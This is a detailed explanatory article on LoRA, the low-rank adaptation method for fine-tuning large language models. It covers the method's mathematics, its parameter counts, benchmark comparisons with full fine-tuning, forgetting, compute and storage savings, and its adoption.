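# LoRA: the 2021 Microsoft paper on low-rank adaptation of large language models

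## What LoRA is and the problem it was designed to solve

LoRA, short for Low-Rank Adaptation, is a method for customizing a large language model. Someone who wants a model to write database queries or summarize conversations usually starts with a base model, already trained on general text, and trains it further on examples of the task, a process called fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the base model's learned numbers, its weights, unchanged and trains a small add-on beside them. Eight Microsoft researchers, among them Edward Hu, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Weizhu Chen, introduced the method in *LoRA* in June 2021. They posted a second version that October, with stronger comparison methods and more timing measurements, and the paper appeared in 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call LoRA the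 de facto standard for fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

### How the idea arose at Microsoft

Sinha's *Perspectives in AI*, an interview for the investment firm Pear VC, gives Hu's account of where the idea came from. Hu, one of the paper's authors, was a resident at Microsoft Research when OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The team wanted to build products on it. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt did not give good enough results. Further training did, but each run needed at least 96 of Nvidia's V100 processors, then scarce, and each saved snapshot of the model took up a terabyte. Switching from one customized model to another took about a minute, which made a separate model for each user impractical.

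*A Note on LoRA* (Fomenko, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a later account written mostly by Chen, puts more weight on the network. Microsoft's engineers had to move model snapshots between machines, sometimes between regions, every time they saved, paused or resumed a run, and the transfers were slow and liable to fail. Both accounts describe an engineering problem that came with GPT-3's size. The team tried existing methods from academic research before settling on the mathematical idea about low rank that gave LoRA its name.

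### Weight matrices and full fine-tuning

A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that a layer of a model multiplies its input by. GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes these lists through 96 blocks in sequence. Each block (often also called a "layer") has an attention layer, which lets each position in the text draw information from other positions. The block's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately.

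The attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix recombines the results. Hu and colleagues treat each of the four as a 12,288 by 12,288 square in GPT-3. The MLP layer has two matrices, one that stretches the list of 12,288 numbers to four times that length and one that shrinks it back. Each MLP matrix is therefore four times as large as an attention matrix, and the MLP layer holds two thirds of the weights in each block. The six matrices contain about 1.8 billion weights per block, or 174 billion over 96 blocks, which is nearly the whole model.

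Full fine-tuning may change all of a model's weights. The training software feeds the model examples of the task, compares its predictions with the desired text, and adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The base model's weights, Φ0, become Φ0 + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the accumulated change. ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ0, so a company that fine-tunes a model with 175 billion weights for ten tasks ends up with ten models of that size, each occupying about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

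This problem was known before GPT-3. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, had already pointed out that N tasks require N times the weights of the original model. They had in mind a cloud service whose customers keep arriving with new tasks. The waste was tolerable with BERT, which has 330 million weights, but GPT-3 is about 500 times larger. Hu and colleagues wanted to compute ΔΦ from a far smaller set of trained numbers, so that each new task would add only that set.

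### The rivals of 2021: adapter layers and prefix tuning

Houlsby and colleagues proposed their own solution, a small extra layer inside the model called an adapter. It takes the list of d numbers from an attention or MLP layer, compresses it to a much shorter list of m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands it back to d numbers and adds the result to the original list. Each adapter has 2md + d + m weights. Houlsby and colleagues put two in every block and trained them, along with a few normalization weights and the final classifier, while the rest of the network stayed frozen. They started the adapters close to the identity function, so the model at first behaved almost as it had before. Training could fail if the adapters started too far from the identity.

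On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, this method came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning while adding 3.6% more weights per task. Covering nine tasks took 1.3 times BERT's weights in total, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning. So by 2019 the storage problem had a decent solution, at least for models of BERT's size.

Adapter layers slowed models down. A processor can do many multiplications at once, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next, and adapters add more layers to this sequence. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. With one input at a time (batch size 1), a pass through the unmodified model took 19.8 milliseconds. A slimmed-down adapter design increased that time by 20.7%, and the design of Houlsby and colleagues increased it by 30.3%. With 16 longer inputs at a time, the same designs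 added only 5.0% and 8.4%, because the processor had enough parallel work to hide much of the delay. The large slowdowns therefore occurred when the model processed one input at a time, which is common when a user sends a request and waits for the reply.

Fomenko and colleagues add a reason for avoiding adapter layers that the 2021 paper left out. Adapter layers make a network deeper, and on GPT-3, which already has 96 blocks, the team found that training often became unstable and on some datasets hardly converged. In a parallel project, Greg Yang, Hu and others found that training settings tuned on a narrow model carried over well to a wider one, but less well to a deeper one. Both experiences pushed the team toward widening the network with something that runs alongside the existing matrices. According to the note, the team omitted this reason in 2021 because they had neither comprehensive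 evidence nor a theory for why depth caused trouble. The note reports no measurements of the instability either, so it is best read as the designers' recollection of their motives.

Prefix tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang proposed at Stanford early in 2021, does not alter the model's layers. It trains a set of vectors that the model treats as extra tokens at the front of the text, and these influence everything that follows. The extra tokens take up part of the model's limited input length, leaving less room for the task. Hu and colleagues also found the method hard to optimize. Adding trainable parameters did not reliably improve results, and on GPT-3 results got worse once the prefix grew past a certain length. Prompt tuning, a simpler method that trains vectors only at the input, gave the Microsoft team inconsistent results across datasets.

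### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. For example, multiplying the column B = (1, 2) by the row A = (3, 4) gives a two-by-two matrix BA with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1. Its output for any input is a multiple of (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), A produces 3 + 4 = 7, and B turns that into (7, 14).

Most two-by-two matrices can't be written as a single column times a single row. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank 2, so it takes a sum of two such products. In general, a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products, which is the same as one product BA in which B has r columns and A has r rows.

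At this size the factorization saves nothing, since B and A together hold four numbers and so does BA. But a square matrix with d rows has d² entries, while the two factors together have only 2dr. When d is in the thousands and r is a single digit, the factors have far fewer entries than the full matrix.

### The method step by step

LoRA applies this to the change in a weight matrix. Let W0 be one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. In the base model, an input x produces the output W0x. With LoRA the output is

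h = W0x + (α/r)BAx

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. W0 stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. The software computes Ax first, which squeezes the input down to r numbers, and then multiplies by B to bring it back to full size. It adds the result to W0x. The two routes run side by side, and there is no nonlinear function between A and B.

A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model. An adapter layer starts only near it. If A and B both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the update to B is proportional to Ax and the update to A is proportional to B. With A random, B changes on the first step and A begins to change after that.

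The factor α/r scales the update, and the person running the training chooses the constant α. Raising the rank r adds more column-times-row products to the sum, and dividing by r offsets the increase. This reduces the need to search again for a good learning rate (the size of each training step) when trying a different rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and did not tune it. They note that with Adam, a common training algorithm, changing α does roughly the same thing as changing the learning rate.

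After training, the software can merge the update into the original weights. W0x and (α/r)BAx are both matrix multiplications of the same x, so the software can add the matrices once, in advance, to get W = W0 + (α/r)BA. If W0 in the small example is the identity matrix and α/r is 1, the merged matrix has rows (4, 4) and (6, 9). It turns the input (1, 1) into (8, 15), which is the sum of the two separate results, (1, 1) and (7, 14). The merged matrix has the same shape as W0, so the customized model runs as fast as the original. An adapter layer can't be merged this way because it has a nonlinear function in its middle.

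Merging is also reversible. Subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W0, and adding another task's product converts the model to that task. The trained matrices A and B for one task make up a LoRA adapter, a small file separate from the base model. (Despite the name, it has little to do with adapter layers.)

A merged model performs only one task, so the adapters have to stay separate when a batch contains requests for different tasks. Merging is mathematically exact, but Fomenko and colleagues warn that it loses information when the base weights are stored in compressed form, such as 4 bits each, because the software often has to round the merged weights again. In production they rarely merged, doing so only for uses that were extremely sensitive to delay and ran one model on many processors.

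The user chooses which matrices to update and the rank r of each update. Hu described these choices to Sinha as the two axes of a plane, with the unchanged base model at the origin and full fine-tuning, which updates every matrix at full rank, in the opposite corner. A LoRA configuration can lie anywhere in between. Near full fine-tuning, LoRA no longer saves parameters, because the two factors that make up the update to a square matrix together have more parameters than the matrix itself once r exceeds half its width.

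### The count for GPT-3

The paper's best-known figure is that LoRA cuts the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. That number comes from a small configuration, which has rank 4 and updates only the query and value matrices.

| What is counted | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 12,288 × 12,288 | 150,994,944 |
| Its rank-4 update | 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) | 98,304 |
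| Updates to two matrices in each of 96 blocks | 98,304 × 2 × 96 | 18,874,368 |

Dividing 175 billion by 18.9 million gives about 9,300, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. The reduction for each adapted matrix is smaller, a factor of 1,536. The rest comes from not updating most of the model, including all of the MLP layers, which contain two thirds of the weights.

The decision to adapt only attention matrices was partly an accident. The 2021 paper gives simplicity and parameter efficiency as the reasons, but according to Fomenko and colleagues, the team had also tried LoRA on the MLP layers, got inconsistent results and lost interest. Several months after publication, the team found a bug in their MLP code. Once they fixed it, LoRA worked there too and often complemented the attention updates. The method therefore doesn't require restricting LoRA to attention, and the factor of 10,000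 applies to only one setting of it.

### The intrinsic-rank hypothesis

LoRA is useful only if a low-rank matrix can express the change to the weights that a task needs. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that it usually can, because the change needed to learn a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". By this they meant that the matrix W0 may have full rank, but the difference between it and a good fine-tuned version is close to a matrix with only a few independent directions.

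The idea behind LoRA came from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). The three Facebook researchers asked why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights. They froze the model and trained only d numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all the weights. They estimated a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. The language model RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to learn to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 for a similar task with about a hundred times as many examples. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, which suggested that GPT-3 might also be customized by training relatively few.

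The bar was lenient. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, 76.5% counts as success, and both tasks had only two possible answers.

This finding also does not by itself imply the hypothesis that Hu and colleagues drew from it. Intrinsic dimension counts how many numbers have to vary across the whole model, whereas rank describes the structure of the change within each matrix, and neither determines the other. Adding a multiple of one fixed random matrix to W0 involves a single adjustable number, yet that matrix will almost certainly have full rank. Conversely, the rank-4 updates to GPT-3 have nearly 19 million adjustable numbers. The 2020 result made it plausible that fine-tuning needs far fewer adjustable numbers than it has, but Hu and colleagues had to train LoRA at different ranks to test whether the change is also low in rank.

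## Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning builds on the intrinsic-rank hypothesis, which holds that the weight change a task needs is low in rank. If that is true, limiting training to low-rank changes need not reduce performance. But some tasks may need a high-rank change. Even where a good low-rank change exists, training may miss it, because adjusting A and B is a different optimization problem from adjusting the whole matrix. The answer also depends on what counts as matching, since two models with the same score on the new task can differ in how much of the base model's ability they have kept.

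### The 2021 results

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three tasks: writing a database query that answers a question (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), and summarizing a chat (SAMSum).

| Method | Weights trained | WikiSQL accuracy | MNLI accuracy | SAMSum (ROUGE-1, word overlap with a human summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8% | 89.5% | 52.0 |
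| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4% | 91.7% | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0% | 91.6% | 53.4 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 million | 71.3% | 91.0% | 51.3 |

Scores typically varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum. LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore tie on WikiSQL, while LoRA's lead of about two points on MNLI is far too large to be noise. But training only the bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its output) also beat full fine-tuning on MNLI, by 1.5 points. Full fine-tuning therefore probably did unusually badly on this task, so LoRA's lead is weak evidence that LoRA is better.

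On smaller models the two methods were again close. RoBERTa-Large averaged 89.0 on the GLUE tests with LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. The methods differed more when GPT-2 medium was trained to turn database facts into sentences. On subject categories that appeared in the training data, full fine-tuning scored 64.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, and LoRA scored 62.1. On categories missing from the training data, full fine-tuning scored 27.7 and LoRA scored 46.7.

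Hu and colleagues tested how much rank a task needs by training GPT-3 with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. When they updated the query and value matrices, accuracy on WikiSQL was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MNLI it was 91.3% and 91.4%. The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. When they updated only the query matrix, WikiSQL accuracy never exceeded 70.5% at any rank tested. With 18 million trainable weights, it was 73.7% when the team updated the query and value matrices, and 71.4% when they updated the query and key matrices.

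Hu and colleagues then analyzed the trained updates with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. If a task needs only a few directions, separate training runs should find the same few. The team compared a rank-8 run with a rank-64 run on a scale where 0 means that two sets of directions have nothing in common and 1 means that one set contains the other. The strongest directions of the two runs overlapped by more than 0.5, and the others overlapped little. Two rank-64 runs with different random starts also shared some directions, whereas two random matrices shared none. The team concluded that the top directions are the useful ones and that the rest may be mostly noise from training.

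The authors also compared an update with the matrix it modifies, using a query matrix from the middle of GPT-3. The rank-4 update had a size of 6.91 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The original matrix had a size of 61.95, but only 0.32 along the update's directions. The update was thus about 21.5 times as large as the original matrix along those directions, a ratio they call the amplification factor. The original matrix had a size of 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own four strongest directions. So LoRA seems to have amplified features that the base model already had but barely used. At rank 64 the factor was only about 2, which fits the idea that most of the extra directions contribute little.

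All of these measurements were made on updates that LoRA produced. They show that extra rank helped little on two tasks, but they don't show what kind of change full fine-tuning makes. The experiments also adapted only the attention layers. In a footnote, the authors wrote that they did not expect a small rank to work for every task. If the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data, they said, retraining the entire model could certainly do better.

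### Code and mathematics

Three years later, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested LoRA on harder tasks. The team, from Columbia University and Databricks, trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics. Some runs used instruction data, meaning questions with answers, and others used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, which resembles pretraining. To give LoRA good conditions, the team applied it to all layers, tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured programming with HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

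| Training data | Test | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 | Best score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code instructions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

On the large raw datasets, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. LoRA trained on 20 billion tokens of code scored about as well as full fine-tuning on 4 billion. The gap in code amounts to only about six of HumanEval's 164 problems, but the gap in mathematics is wider and comes from a test with 1,319. On instruction data, LoRA at rank 256 matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Lower ranks fell short on code, where rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes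 through the data. On a broad mixture of chat and other instructions, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues also measured the approximate rank of the weight changes made by full fine-tuning, which the 2021 paper had not done. They subtracted the base weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in the difference. For raw code, this number was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter at the earliest checkpoint, and it rose with further training. In one query matrix with 4,096 rows, it was about 2,000.

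This shows that full fine-tuning doesn't always make a low-rank change, but some low-rank change might still work as well, which is all LoRA needs. The authors acknowledge this and note that they analyzed only the raw-code runs. They also found that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of directions, so some of the high rank may have little to do with the task.

### Forgetting and intruder dimensions

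Training a model on a new subject tends to damage its earlier abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured this forgetting with three tests of common sense and elementary science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on these tests, and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After training on code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at programming and forgot less. In mathematics, LoRA at that rank forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. LoRA also preserved more variety in the programs the model wrote. As in the 2021 finding on unfamiliar categories, a restricted update fits the new data less closely and leaves more of the old model intact.

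In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score the same also have the same internal structure. They applied SVD to weight matrices before and after training and examined the ten strongest directions of each tuned matrix. They called a direction an intruder dimension if it was nearly perpendicular to every direction of the original matrix. Intruder dimensions almost never appeared in fully fine-tuned models but did appear in LoRA models, at ranks up to 256 on Llama-2-7B. A rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics had none.

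Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions was strongly correlated with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.971). On Llama-2-7B the correlation was weaker, at 0.59. The number had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task in either case. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the team shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

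So intruder dimensions cause some forgetting, but they can't be its only cause, because full fine-tuning usually forgot more with almost none of them. They matter most when they accumulate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost its earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. A learning rate that was too high could also make LoRA forget more, even on a single task. LoRA therefore tends to forget less, but this depends on how people use it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports that plain LoRA loses a substantial part of the model's earlier skills, and that penalizing harmful changes recovers about 4 percentage points.

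### Capacity, layers and learning rates

The most systematic defense of LoRA is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. They mainly measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the text in its training examples. On two datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, loss fell along nearly the same curve for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA followed this curve for a while and then fell behind, and it fell behind sooner at lower ranks.

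Schulman and colleagues attribute this to capacity. An adapter with few weights can store only a limited amount of information, and once it is full, it learns less from further examples. They cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, two of LoRA's inventors, that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and they estimate that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token.

These figures allow a rough check against the results of Biderman and colleagues. Twenty billion tokens of code hold about 20 billion bits, a generous estimate because it counts the bits needed to memorize the text word for word. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model slightly larger than theirs, has 0.70 billion weights and could store 1.4 billion bits. The data hold about 14 times that, so LoRA's failure on raw code is unsurprising. But the code instructions hold only about 73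 million bits. A rank-64 adapter could store almost five times that and still fell well short of full fine-tuning, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to rank. When Schulman and colleagues raised the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment, LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank did not help. They suspect that the product BA is harder to optimize than a full matrix. This gap may be avoidable in practice, because both methods did best with small batches.

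The choice of layers made a large difference. Updating the attention layers at rank 256 gave worse results than updating the MLP layers at rank 128, although both sets of updates had about 250 million weights. Adding attention updates to MLP updates did not improve results further. Biderman and colleagues had found much the same. The MLP layers, which the 2021 experiments left out, therefore matter most, at least for these newer models and datasets.

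LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, its best rate was 9.8 times as high, so a comparison that uses one rate for both is unfair to at least one of them. Nobody has a good explanation for this ratio. The theory that Schulman and colleagues tried predicts a ratio equal to the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which is 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and their α of 32.

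The team can explain why the best learning rate hardly depends on rank. Dividing by r, the rank, makes the update an average of r column-times-row products. At the first training step, each product has the same expected change, so the average does too, regardless of r. Early in training, the curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

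Researchers still disagree about α. Schulman and colleagues kept it at 32 for every rank and found no better setting. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks helped only when α grew with the rank, as 2r. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 2r with a fixed α of 8 and got equal accuracy on the new task but more forgetting with the fixed value. Schulman's team measured how well models learned but did not test for forgetting, so their results don't show whether a fixed α increases it.

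### Reinforcement learning

Schulman and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1 in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and the training software rewards the good ones. They had predicted this by calculating how much there is to learn.

They used a method called policy gradient, in which each attempt at a problem changes the weights by the product of a direction and a number. The direction is the one that would make the attempted answer more likely, and computing it doesn't require knowing whether the answer was right. The number measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the average. Only the number carries information about what the trainer wants, and for a right-or-wrong answer it carries about one bit, however long the answer is. In supervised training, by contrast, every token of an example carries information.

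Schulman and colleagues' experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, almost ten times that number. They apply the same argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained on 5.3 million attempts, and predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

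The calculation shows that a small adapter has enough capacity, but not that a rank-1 change can express the skill or that training will find it. Experiments are better evidence for that. On grade-school and competition mathematics, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. On a larger and harder set of problems, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model learned at almost the same pace with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning, and scored about equally well on a separate mathematics competition. The model-sharing company Hugging Face repeated the test on a 3-billion-weight model in a guide also titled *LoRA Without Regret*. With rank 1 and a learning rate ten times higher, LoRA's reward curve matched that of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where software can check the answer. The one-bit limit also applies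 only to methods that reduce each attempt to a single score.

### Comparisons and variants in 2026

Much of the earlier disagreement may come from uneven tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that reexamined claims of parity. Many of those claims relied on scores from the same data used to pick the best checkpoint. The 2021 paper did something similar on GPT-3, reporting the best validation result of each run. Under stricter rules, Chen and colleagues found that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

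Alderete and colleagues, most of them at Fiddler AI, then ran a tightly controlled comparison. They trained two models of 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe: an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right as GPT-3 does. The main tests used 15 random seeds per condition. They first used standard learning rates, which were ten times higher for LoRA, and full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on the encoder and about 2.7 on the decoder.

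Next they searched for the best rate for each method on the encoder. Both best rates were a quarter of the standard ones, so the ratio between them was still ten. But the standard rates had lowered LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At the best rates, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1% on new test prompts from the same collection, a difference well inside the 2-point margin the team had set in advance. They did not repeat the search for the decoder, where the gap might also shrink.

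LoRA also gained 4 points, matching full fine-tuning at the standard learning rates, when the decoder had to follow its verdict with a one-sentence reason. The team had predicted the opposite because a longer output seemed harder for a low-rank update. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. One small model and one task can't establish whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning in large models, but the experiment shows that the learning rate alone can cause a gap of two or three points.

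Researchers have also developed dozens of LoRA variants in response to the gap on hard tasks. ReLoRA periodically merges the adapter into the weights and starts a new one, so that many low-rank updates add up to one of higher rank. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A. PiSSA initializes A and B from the strongest directions of the original matrix, whereas standard LoRA starts A with random numbers and B with zeros. Researchers usually report that their own variants improve on standard LoRA.

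*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on 22 language and image tasks. With well-chosen settings, the original LoRA matched or beat most of them, though a few may be real improvements. The learning rate affected results more than any other setting for both LoRA and the variants, so a variant can look better simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline. If a LoRA model falls short, these results suggest searching for a better learning rate before switching to a variant. Variants don't necessarily avoid LoRA's side effects either. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in all four that they examined, including LoRA+ and PiSSA.

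## What LoRA makes cheaper and how it was adopted

Where LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, the reason to use it is that it takes fewer computing resources. The 2021 paper reports that LoRA cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, but only the size of the saved file shrank in the same proportion. The reported improvements in memory use, speed and total storage were much smaller.

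| Cost on GPT-3 | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| File saved for one task | 350 GB | 35 MB | 10,000-fold |
| Storage for 100 customized models | 35 TB | 354 GB | 99-fold |
| Memory during training | 1.2 TB | 350 GB | 3.4-fold |
| Training speed per processor | 32.5 tokens per second | 43.1 tokens per second | 25% less time per token |

### Storage

A 35 MB adapter works only with the 350 GB base model, so n customized models take up 350 GB plus n times 35 MB. LoRA therefore saves no disk space for a single model. Compared with storing a full copy of each model, it reduces storage by a factor of 99 for 100 models, and by a factor of only 5,000 for 10,000 models. The saving matters most to a company with many customers, or to hobbyists who share adapters for a base model they have all downloaded.

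People now often train larger adapters on smaller models, which also makes the reduction in trained weights and file size smaller. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 27 billion weights. One user's rank-16 run on it, published as *qwen3.8 27b merged*, trained 109 million weights, or 0.40% of the total, a 250-fold reduction. A rank-64 adapter for the same model, *Qwen3.8 27B Lora 20260826*, is a file of about 934 MB, only about 58 times smaller than the base weights, which fill about 54 GB at two bytes each.

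### Memory

Adam, the training algorithm used on GPT-3, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, called the optimizer state. Full fine-tuning therefore has to store at least three numbers per weight, including the weight itself. LoRA keeps averages only for A and B, which are tiny, and this accounts for most of the fall in memory use from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

The remaining 350 GB is the size of GPT-3's weights. LoRA can't reduce memory use below that without compressing the weights, because every training example still passes through the whole model.

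Full fine-tuning often needs even more memory than the GPT-3 figures suggest, because training software tends to store the optimizer state at higher precision than the weights. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model. LoRA takes only slightly more than running it, so anyone who can run a model is close to being able to customize it.

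### Computation

LoRA reduces computation by at most a third. Counting the multiplications that one token requires for an N × N weight matrix W shows why.

Under full fine-tuning, the forward pass multiplies the input x by W, which takes N² multiplications. The software then works backward through the layers to find out how to reduce the error in the model's prediction. At each matrix, it calculates how the error depends on x, so that it can pass corrections to earlier layers, and how the error depends on each entry of W. Each of these two calculations takes another N² multiplications, for a total of 3N².

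LoRA skips the last calculation, because W is frozen. It still needs the other two, since corrections for the adapters in earlier layers have to travel back through the frozen matrices. That leaves 2N². At rank R, A and B together have 2NR entries, and the software trains them, so they need all three calculations, which cost 6NR. LoRA's total is 2N² + 6NR, and its share of the full cost is

(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

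Training with LoRA takes about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, plus a fraction equal to the number of added weights divided by the number of frozen weights. For GPT-3 at rank 4, that fraction is less than 0.1%. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 256, it is 12.5%, which brings the total to 79% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The saving disappears when there are a third as many added weights as frozen ones.

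GPT-3's training time per token fell by a quarter instead of a third, probably because the count leaves out work that LoRA doesn't reduce, such as comparing positions in the attention layers and moving data between processors. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's replication of Thinking Machines Lab's results also used about two thirds of the compute.

These figures measure computation per token, so the saving can disappear if LoRA needs more tokens to learn as much. In the raw-code experiment by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA needed five times as many tokens as full fine-tuning to reach about the same score, and more than three times the computation.

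### Serving one model or many

An operator can merge a trained adapter into the model's weights or keep it separate. A merged adapter adds no delay, but the merged model does only one task. Keeping 100 merged versions of GPT-3 ready to answer requests would take 350 GB of processor memory for each, and processor memory costs far more than disk space.

If the adapters stay separate, one copy of the base model can serve all 100. The server collects requests from different customers into a batch and computes W0x for all of them together. It then computes BAx for each request using that customer's A and B, and adds the two results.

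At rank 16, an adapter adds only about 0.3% to the multiplications in one of GPT-3's attention matrices. But graphics processors (GPUs) handle many small multiplications with different matrices less efficiently than a few large ones. In October 2023, Lequn Chen, Zihao Ye and colleagues addressed this with Punica, a serving system whose central routine handles the small multiplications for many adapters in one operation. They reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with about 2 milliseconds added per token. The older systems could not batch requests for different adapters, so the factor of 12 mostly measures the benefit of sharing the base model. According to Thinking Machines Lab, two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, can now batch such requests too.

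A small adapter can also be cheap to run if it is kept separate from the base model's weights, because hundreds of customers can then share one server. A customer who sends ten requests a day could not justify the cost of a dedicated server for a large model.

### From a research package to a common tool

Hu and colleagues published their code in 2021 as microsoft/LoRA, a package for the programming library PyTorch, along with trained adapters for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They could not release adapters for GPT-3 because its weights were private. Few people outside the large companies had a model big enough to need LoRA at the time.

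Open-weight models changed that, starting with image generators. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, came out in August 2022. In December the developer Simo Ryu released code for training LoRA adapters for it. The adapters took up a few megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for the model, and users began to share adapters for art styles, fictional characters and, more troublingly, real people.

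For text, the turning point was LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights that Meta released to researchers in February 2023. The weights leaked within days. Also in February, Hugging Face introduced PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), a library that lets users add LoRA to a model with a few lines of code. In March a Stanford group used eight data-center GPUs to fully fine-tune the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions, producing a chatbot-like model called Alpaca. Days later the programmer Eric Wang published Alpaca-LoRA, which used PEFT to do much the same in a few hours on one gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 112 GB, by the rule of thumb from Li and colleagues.

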